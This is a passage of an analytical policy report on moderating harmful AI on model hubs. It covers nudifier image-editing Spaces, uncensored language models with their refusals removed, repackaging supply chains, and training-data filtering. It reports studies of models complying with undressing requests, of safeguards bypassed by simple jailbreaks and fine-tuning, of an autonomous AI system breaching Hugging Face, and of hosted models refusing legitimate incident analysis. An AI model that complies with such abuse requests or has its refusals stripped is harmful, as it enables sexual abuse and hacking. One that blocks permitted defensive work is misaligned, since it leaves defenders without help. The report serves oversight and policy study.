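The researchers therefore directly tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated photograph of a clothed woman and one short, plainly worded request to undress her. Seven complied. Nine is a small sample, but these are the models a visitor is most likely to encounter first. The researchers didn't reword the request for the two that didn't comply, so seven is a minimum. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging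 Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

To measure demand, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what people typed into them for a week. Every visitor got an error message, and the Spaces never produced a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used another AI model to classify these and checked some of its answers by hand. The percentages they report work out roughly as follows:

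- 789 requests (73%) were sexual.
- 655 of the sexual requests (83%) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95% of the people targeted were women.
- 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure. This fits the evidence from 4chan that most targets are now people who aren't famous. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

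They call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable compared with Spaces that openly offer to undress people, but less convincing for image-editing Spaces in general. Someone whom ChatGPT has turned away may try every new Space that appears, while someone who wants to remove a background has dozens of other tools. The figure also counts requests rather than people, so anyone who reworded a request after getting the error message would be counted again for each new wording. It comes from one week on a handful of unfamiliar Spaces.

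The case for a filter doesn't depend on the exact share, though. Spaces that nobody had promoted received about 53 requests for sexual images of minors in a week, which is a serious problem even if most other visitors to the site want ordinary edits.

The audit also found written posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services on price and on how well they preserved the victim's face. Moderators can understand such posts without technical tools, so the posts' presence suggests that the difficulty of inspecting weights explains only part of the site's enforcement record.

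### Whether Hugging Face could filter Spaces

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Both statements appeared in WIRED, and Senator Maggie Hassan raised them in a letter to the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July 2026.

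Hassan is the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), which published the letter. She asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried either kind of filtering and, if so, which technical limits had stopped it. She also asked what review a Space received before it went public, how many Spaces the company had found that could make NCII, how many of those it had removed, and how a person could report that someone had used a Space to make intimate images of them. She set a deadline of 20 August.

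France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Hugging Face had already changed its terms after pressure from Australia's eSafety regulator.

The company's technical argument has some merit. Each Space is a separate program, and its author decides how the request reaches the model and how the picture comes back. Some Spaces pass the work to outside services. Hugging Face therefore has no single point across 1.5 million programs where it could insert one filter and be sure of catching everything.

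But it doesn't need to catch everything to do much better than 3%. Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded every request sent to their own Spaces, so individual authors can monitor requests. Hugging Face could require authors of public image-editing Spaces to add a check, or make one a condition of free computing. It also owns Gradio, the software many authors use to build their Spaces' interfaces, and could add a filter to it that is on by default. Some authors would switch it off, but many others have probably never thought about adding one.

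A hub can also test apps instead of reading requests. On 5 August 2026 AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added an account of a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce NCII. Such testing makes what Hugging Face said about filtering every prompt and output less important, without refuting it, because a hub that knows which Spaces will undress people can hide them until their authors add safeguards. The hub would have to repeat the test, since an author can change the code after passing. In most countries it also couldn't test directly for CSAM without making illegal images, so it would have to rely on checking requests and photographs for that.

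A filter that checks only the finished picture can recognise nudity but not consent, so it blocks lawful erotica along with abuse. A filter that compares the original photograph with the result can detect that a clothed person has been made naked, which makes the likely purpose clear in any of the 33 languages. This would still stop some people from editing pictures of themselves, but that seems a small loss on a free public demo.

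### Designed for harm or merely capable of it

Hugging Face can't see how people use the models it stores, so it has to judge the files. Its rule on hacking tools therefore depends heavily on the word "designed", and a case from October 2026 shows how hard that word is to apply.

Early that month, Hugging Face took down an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered several other uncensored models in November. One was the gated model, another version of GLM-5.3 with the same name as the deleted one except for the words about hacking.

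If the company was enforcing a rule against advertising models for attacks, it wasn't doing so consistently. Stokel-Walker found models that other accounts openly marketed for offensive hacking. The creators of one claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware and programs that secretly record what people type. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

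Removing one of many similar models does very little by itself. The value of d, as defined earlier, is close to 1, and users can pick the next search result without leaving the site. More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. To have a real effect, the company would need to act against a whole category, which requires a definition it can apply thousands of times.

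Intent is a poor basis for such a definition, because an uploader can hide it by changing a title and it may not affect what the model can do. The original GLM-5.3 is already a capable hacking tool. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, and they report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Stokel-Walker describes other tests by the same team, in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. An uncensored copy saves an attacker the step of getting past the safeguards, but much of the danger was already there when Z.AI published the weights.

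A ban on everything capable of harm would be too broad. It would remove GLM-5.3 and most other strong coding models, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who defend computer systems.

US copyright law makes a similar distinction for tools that break digital locks on films and software. Since 1998 it has banned selling or distributing such a tool if its maker designed it primarily to break the locks, if it has little other commercially significant use, or if someone markets it for breaking them. Hugging Face's written rule resembles the first of these conditions, but the October removal looks more like an application of the third.

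The second test would be useful for narrow tools. An adapter that makes sexual images of one named woman has hardly any other use, so a moderator who knows what it does needn't guess at the uploader's motives. A Space for undressing people in photographs is nearly as clear a case. An uncensored language model will write ransomware, but it will also answer a novelist's questions about poison or help a researcher study hate speech. The second test is of little help with such a model, so the hub has to rely on the uploader's description of it.

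A rule about descriptions is still worth enforcing. It makes the most dangerous versions harder for a beginner to find and stops uploaders from openly advertising models for crime on the site. A hub can also enforce it with little effort by searching titles and model pages. Uploaders can get round it by using bland file names, as the Civitai archivists did.

General-purpose image editors fall between these cases. Most were not designed for abuse, but seven of the nine that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested would undress a woman on request. A workable rule for hosted tools could require operators to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The nudifier ban that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 takes roughly this approach. Such a rule suits Spaces much better than downloadable weights.

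### Should the site host uncensored models?

Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the site is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the modified model to everybody. This is the best argument for removal. It assumes only that many less capable people will use what is easy to find, not that a takedown stops experts.

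Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that stops models from refusing requests, replies that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Weidmann also says that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dispute. That may be true, but download counts can't confirm it because they don't record why people want a model.

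Hugging Face's own experience is better evidence for the defenders of hosting. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that staff first tried and failed to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack material, which a provider's filter can easily mistake for an attack in progress. Boudier, who works for Hugging Face, advises companies to set up an open model on their own machines before they need one.

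The incident shows that defenders need models that will handle such material, but not that anonymous strangers need to be able to download them. Hugging Face could restrict models advertised for hacking to security firms and researchers that its own staff approve. This would burden small teams and independent researchers, and one approved user could leak the file, but someone other than the uploader would do the vetting.

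Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, takes a harder line in the Taiwanese report, saying that the benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks and that nobody can control a model once it is released. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" and would like people to be able to customise models without removing every safeguard.

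These arguments are about language models, and they are a weak defence of hosting tools that undress people in photographs, which have few lawful uses and identifiable victims. Hugging Face could remove the image-editing Spaces that do this without resolving the dispute over uncensored chatbots.

### What Nvidia's purchase could change

Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, its chief executive announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The deal has not closed. On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it still needed regulators' approval. Until it closes, Hugging Face remains responsible for its own moderation, including the October removal.

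Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. The announcement lists safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but doesn't mention any change to the content rules.

Lack of money would be less of an excuse under the new owner. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company and could easily pay for more moderators, regular testing of Spaces and the computing that filters need. Its commercial interest is less clear. People often buy Nvidia graphics cards to run models at home, so the company gains when open-weight models are plentiful and easy to get. But Nvidia, unlike a smaller, independent Hugging Face, needs US government licences to export its best chips to some countries, which gives it a reason to avoid a scandal in Washington.

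Competition law could complicate moderation. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has more than 500 of its own open models on Hugging Face. If it removed versions of a competitor's model on safety grounds, the competitor could complain that safety was a pretext. Clear public rules, applied equally to Nvidia's models, would be the best protection against that charge. The current practice of deleting one model and leaving a nearly identical one online would be hard to defend.

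Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put the leading supplier of AI chips and the largest model hub under one owner, making it easier for governments to know whom to regulate. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing to investors, lists a new risk that governments might restrict open-source models in ways that affect the platform.

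## Language models with their refusals removed

People with modest technical skills can cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open-weight language model, and the model usually stays about as capable as before. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that this costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, one of the largest open-weight models. Most people who use a model without refusals download one that somebody else has altered.

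People get models with their refusals removed from Hugging Face and from GitHub, the main site for sharing computer code. Identifiable companies run both sites, so governments at least have someone to regulate, although Representative Andy Ogles described such models as available on "kind of the black market" after a demonstration for members of the US Congress in April 2026 (WYSU, 2026).

### Who makes the models and who copies them

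The fullest account of this supply chain comes from 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. 10a Labs is an AI security company. It searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything from 15 accounts that it already knew to be prolific. This produced 17,727 repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 date from January 2024 to early March 2026:

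- 3,471 were original uncensored models.
- 8,164 were repackaged copies.
- 547 were blends of several models.
- 178 were harmful datasets, not models.

The 3,471 originals had 8,164 copies, an average of about 2.4 each. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each on average, while everyone else's averaged about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies.

Removing a model's refusals and repackaging the result are mostly the work of different people. At least 1,055 accounts made original models with their refusals removed, and 61% of them made only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, and three of these produced 52% of all the copies. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also repackaged models.

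Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a free program automated most of the work. Over the next four and a half months, the rate was about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other 46% came to roughly 155 a month (0.46 × 338), still well above 89, so the program doesn't explain the whole increase.

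### Why the copies outlast the original

Unlike an adapter, a repackaged copy is a complete model that runs on its own, and it is usually posted under a different account from the original. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copy remains available. Many users already wanted the copy because it's the version that fits on their computer.

Matching hashes would help less here than with the Civitai archivists' exact duplicates, because compressing a model changes its hash. A hub would need a separate hash for every repackaged version. It would be simpler to read the descriptions, since repackagers generally name the original so that people can find their copies. When a hub removes an original, it could also remove the copies that name it. This would work until repackagers stopped naming their sources, which would also make their copies harder to find.

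10a Labs goes further and argues that a model is not, in practice, available at scale until someone repackages it. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), gives some reason for doubt. It found that more than half of the uncensored models on Hugging Face were in a format meant for home computers, but that uncompressed models were downloaded most. Neither study settles the point, because Sokhansanj counted a model as uncompressed whenever its labels didn't indicate otherwise.

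### Removing the three largest repackagers

10a Labs concludes that repackaging is the narrowest point in the supply chain. The arithmetic looks promising. The three largest accounts had published 2,905, 936 and 364 copies:

(2,905 + 936 + 364) / 8,164 = 4,205 / 8,164 ≈ 51.5%

Deleting all three would leave 3,959 copies, or about 1.1 for each original. The originals would also remain, and somebody could repackage them again.

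The sum is also correct only if nobody else takes over the work. The other thousand or so repackagers would each have to make about four more copies to replace all 4,205. The work is partly automated, and a new account is free. The largest repackager takes requests from the public and has had roughly 3,000 discussions, and those users could ask someone else. The three accounts are large because they are efficient, not because they control something scarce, as the few banks that served spammers did.

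The 51.5% also excludes copies outside Hugging Face, because 10a Labs did not count models on ModelScope, on private sites or in direct downloads. A takedown can't remove copies on people's own disks.

Closing these accounts would harm lawful sharing to different degrees. The smallest of the three has more than 26,000 models, and only 364 are uncensored, so a hub would do better to delete those files than to close the account. 10a Labs puts the uncensored share at 80% for the largest account, but this figure needs checking because its figure for the smallest is 6%, while its own counts give about 1.4%. The smallest account describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so the three accounts may belong to only two groups.

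One of the three, the account with 936 copies, has already disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs noticed this after collecting its data and doesn't say whether the site or the owner was responsible. It says the copies persist elsewhere but reports no measurement. Someone could still test this by checking how many of the 936 models are available in the same format from another account. Until then, the best available case provides almost no evidence about displacement. People uploaded between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models of all kinds each month in early 2026, so the loss equals about one month's uploads.

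The number of files is a poor measure of use here, as it is on Civitai, but Sokhansanj's study also includes downloads. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty had 85.8%. The account at the top of 10a Labs' list was also the largest in this study, with 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads.

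So the immediate drop from closing a few accounts could be large, even when measured by use, but it is unclear how long it would last. Downloads also overstate the number of people using these models, since a rented machine may download the same model each time it starts. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models whose refusals were intact. The total of 43.1 million downloads is not enormous for Hugging Face, where one popular ordinary model had 38.4 million.

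### Ollama's registry

The other candidate for a chokepoint is Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. It manages the models on a machine and can fetch new ones from online registries (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026, *OllamaDrama*). Ollama also has its own registry. Users can alter the program, but the registry is a server, and its operator can remove a model from it for everyone.

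10a Labs looked for uncensored models in software on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to one. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models powered 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's inclusion in Ollama's registry, which lets developers add it with one command.

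Removing that family would interrupt hundreds of applications. An active developer could point the software to another source fairly quickly. But many of these projects look small or abandoned, with an average of about seven "stars" (GitHub's version of a like) each, so they might stay broken. A beginner who tried to install one would get an error. This would be a modest gain, because it would hinder the people with the least skill, who also depend most on ready-made tools.

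The evidence that Ollama drives demand is weaker. New applications that use uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the program that automated uncensoring was released, so 10a Labs links it to Ollama's development. But developers were making more AI software of every kind in 2025, and 10a Labs doesn't check whether these applications grew faster than ones that use ordinary open-weight models.

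Removal from the registry wouldn't affect models already installed. Elzer and colleagues cite one count of nearly 20,000 Ollama installations visible from the open internet, and another of 152,137 addresses over about a year. Neither count includes machines that aren't exposed to the internet.

Commercial sellers also use models made by hobbyists. One AI service commissioned an uncensored model from a hobbyist developer and sells access to it. Payment firms could pressure that company, but volunteers have already published 73 repackaged versions of its model.

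### What the applications are for

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless ones. Someone who summarises police reports, for example, might reasonably want a model that doesn't refuse to process descriptions of violence, but their project could be classified as "ambiguous" at best. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software were 16% each.

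The malicious category is broad too. It includes tools for hacking, fraud and malware, as well as "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". There were 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 in the category were something else. Those could include fraud tools and lawful adult fiction.

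The classification itself is also uncertain, because GPT-5 made a single pass and no person checked its accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose it mislabels one application in ten, in both directions. If p is the true malicious share, then:

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.25, so p ≈ 0.19

With one error in five, p falls to about 0.08. The true share could also be above 25% if GPT-5 missed malicious tools with innocent descriptions.

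Other researchers did check their labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, gathered 17,104 models related to uncensoring and built a checked set of 2,436, in which a model counted as censored only if two annotators agreed. Sokhansanj compared five AI graders with human labels on 300 answers. The worst grader agreed with the human labels about whether a model had complied with a request in 68.3% of cases, and GPT-5 agreed in 99.7%. GPT-5's result is encouraging for 10a Labs, which used the same model, but judging the purpose of a piece of software is much harder than judging whether a chatbot answered a question.

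The 25% therefore suggests that openly malicious projects are a substantial minority. It is a share of projects, so it doesn't show that a quarter of users are criminals.

### What removing refusals adds

Sokhansanj also tested the effect of the alterations by putting 50 requests, on subjects such as crime, disinformation and discrimination, to 20 uncensored models and five ordinary ones. The ordinary models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the uncensored models with 80.0%. Some models with 14 billion parameters (another word for weights) complied as often as models five times their size. The test didn't measure how much the answers would help anyone, and a small model may comply but give a wrong answer.

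For hacking, Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 gives much better evidence of capability. Fasano and colleagues compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In one test, the models tried to write complete attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, zero.

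The developer's own figures also suggest a large improvement, for which four successes alone would be weak evidence. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai's score on the browser test rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

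Few of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted could do anything like this. Its data end five months before GLM-5.3's release, and 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), and GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary home computer. The evidence of mass copying is therefore mostly about small models, while the evidence of serious hacking ability is about a very large one. That gap may not last, because a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary. It also reports that uncensored versions were already circulating by the end of September.

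Deleting versions whose refusals have been removed, as Hugging Face did with one in October, would do little to hinder a competent attacker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 could help develop attacks even with its safeguards in place. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic's team still got past them. Refusals matter more for plain requests from people who wouldn't know how to get around them.

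There is little evidence of actual harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* offers anecdotes about uncensored models more generally. Several people said they had used them to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research a bombing.

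### The July 2026 breach

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders. The company's staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the attacker's AI agents had done. Hosted models blocked the material, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this kind of analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other attack data inside the company.

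Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaint to the providers. It couldn't identify the model behind the attack, which may have been a hosted model whose safeguards had failed or an open-weight model with no safeguards.

The case supports uncensored models less than it first appears to, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, without needing to have its refusals removed. The model was useful partly because its safeguards were loose, which would also help an attacker. A ban on uncensored derivatives would not have affected Hugging Face's response, but a ban on releasing models like GLM-5.2 would have prevented it.

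Hosted providers could meet some of this need by approving security teams in advance. Partners in Anthropic's programme for selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a small company may not get approval before an attack, and it would still have to send its data to another company.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects open-weight models to help attackers find flaws and run long scams, and argues that policy must do more than deny attackers access. That seems right for skilled attackers, since deleting a few accounts won't stop them. Hubs and registries can still make uncensored models less convenient for everyone else, and the breach is little reason not to.

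## Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals takes little effort because the knowledge needed to answer the refused requests is still in the weights. If the developer keeps the relevant material out of the training data, the model never acquires the ability, so removing its refusals does not provide it. Anyone who wants the ability has to train it in, which takes suitable data, computing power and some skill.

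Filtering gives more protection when the missing ability is harder to teach. For sexual images, the evidence is discouraging. Filtering looks more useful for specialised biology, mainly because some of the necessary data is hard to get.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the web. The German nonprofit LAION published it in March 2022, and developers used it to train many image models, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained more than 3,000 links to suspected CSAM, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION took the list offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed.

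The cleaning did not change models that developers had already trained. At about the same time, Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its copy from Hugging Face without a public explanation. The model was almost two years old by then, and other accounts continued to offer copies. The 1.x family was still popular for making CSAM in late 2025, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

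Image models can combine things they have learned separately, so a model trained on images of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any. The abuse images in LAION-5B were therefore probably not the main reason the models could make such material. To prevent this, a developer has to remove either the images of children or the pornography from the training data.

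Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tried removing the pornography. It trained version 2.0, released in November 2022, on a part of LAION-5B from which it had filtered adult content. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, later counted the models on Civitai that users had derived from each generation:

| Generation | Adult content filtered out? | Adult models on Civitai | Adult models per non-adult model |
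|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not stated | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of adult models fell about 199-fold, from 37,075 for version 1.x to 186 for version 2.x, but most of that drop isn't specific to adult content, because people mostly didn't build on version 2 at all. The ratios of adult to non-adult models (0.49 and 0.20) imply that non-adult models fell from about 75,700 to about 930, an 81-fold drop. The ratio itself fell by a further factor of about 2.5.

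The filter may also have caused some of Stable Diffusion 2.0's general unpopularity. Reddit users complained that the model was bad at depicting nudity, but also celebrities and artists' styles, and Stability AI had changed other parts of the model at the same time. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that such changes and users' preferences may have contributed.

Users also had no need to defeat the filter, because they could keep using version 1.5. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would have held if no alternative had existed. After the complaints, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on adult content with SDXL. If only one developer filters its training data, it can lose users to its own earlier releases as well as to competitors.

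### Which video models people misuse

Kamachee and colleagues argue that video models are now following the same course as image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, reported discovering more than 260 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024.

To find out which models people use for adult video, the researchers took ten open-weight model families that each had over 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched for each family by name on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models, then compared the family's share of adult results with its share of other results. Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 40% of the adult results on Reddit but 16% of the others. Among models on Civitai and the archive, it accounted for 62% of the adult results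 and 41% of the others. It also accounted for 94% of the finished adult videos on Civitai, but this mostly reflects its general popularity, since it accounted for 91% of the other videos there.

The evidence on how data choices affect misuse of the ten video models is thin, although the paper's subtitle states that company choices "predictably shape" misuse. Alibaba says in one sentence of its technical report that it scored all its training data for adult content and filtered it, yet its model, Wan, is the one people use most for adult video. The developer of Mochi 1 reports no filtering, and Mochi accounts for less than 1% of the adult results on Reddit and among the shared models. Alibaba's filter may have been lax, or people may choose Wan because it makes better videos. The researchers asked all ten developers for details and got one brief reply. Their measure counts lawful pornography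 along with NCII.

The comparison between generations of Stable Diffusion therefore supports the argument better than the video data does, because the same company released models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, and said that it had filtered the data for version 2.

### Removing children from the pictures

Child-safety groups, including Thorn, recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether such filtering would work.

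The first difficulty is finding the pictures. The researchers tried more than 20 automatic detectors on images and captions. The best found 93.9% of the child images in a sample from CC3M, a public dataset of captioned pictures, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the sample's images without children. Filtering the whole dataset with it removed 27% of the pictures and still left many children behind:

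2,267,817 images × 41.9% showing people × 16.9% of those showing children × 6.1% missed ≈ 9,800

At the same miss rate, a dataset of two billion pictures would retain millions of child images.

The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion models from scratch, with and without the filter, on CC3M and on a larger set of 34 million pictures containing faces. They couldn't lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they asked for a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results. If r is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

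1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The measure of difficulty was the smallest number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. For the filtered models it was 12 on CC3M and 9 on the larger dataset. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per picture, and a picture takes seconds to make. The filter did make the children look older, by at least six years on average.

Fine-tuning removed most of the limited protection that filtering gave. After 16 minutes of training on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and the model trained on more data needed no extra attempts. The children still looked two to three years older. Filtering also had no detectable effect on personalisation, which teaches a model to draw one particular person, as the adapters on Civitai did. Only five people judged that part of the test, so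 it could have missed a small effect.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to produce content that even a perfect filter would have removed from its training data. One experiment imitated a perfect filter by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. Before fine-tuning, no prompt produced the character. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

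The filter also had side effects. One filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and requests for a "woman" or "mother" were less likely to produce images of young women.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give "no protection to open-weight models". That is right for anyone willing to fine-tune a model, but it may be too strong for people who only use what they can download. Kamachee and colleagues note that many people who make NCII are teenagers with little skill, and compare filtering to measures against piracy. In one study, removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the files. Filtering image data can work in a similar way only if altered models are also hard to find, so it depends heavily on how the hubs handle those models.

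### Deep Ignorance

Filtering has held up better against factual knowledge. The main experiment is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether a language model could remain ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. The researchers used a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge and built the filter in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. It passed documents with fewer than two of these terms, which was almost 92% of the main training set.
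2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remainder and decided which to discard.

Keyword searches take little computing power, and they leave only a small share of the text for the classifier to read in the second stage. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents. They accepted losing many harmless texts in order to miss fewer relevant ones.

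The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the filtered text for some models and the full, unfiltered text for one. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense.

The standard multiple-choice test on this subject is an unreliable measure of what a model doesn't know, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, when random guessing should get 25%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

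The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the knowledge and then undergone attempts to suppress it. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid the suppression but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

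This was a large improvement on earlier defences, but 305 million tokens is still only about 0.06% of the number used to train the models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, and treat it as enough to recover the lost knowledge.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle, because the biology questions and documents they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker would need experts to assemble a truly dangerous equivalent. But if the first attacker shares the dataset or the retrained model, later attackers won't have to pay for their own.

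### Supplying the missing facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models on each question with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. Suppression added after training prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with the summary.

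This matters more as people connect models to search tools. The researchers reply that someone who can search for the paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is fair for a question with a one-line answer, but less convincing for a task that requires combining many papers, where a beginner would get stuck. Casper and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested how much ignorance of a field hinders a large model that can search.

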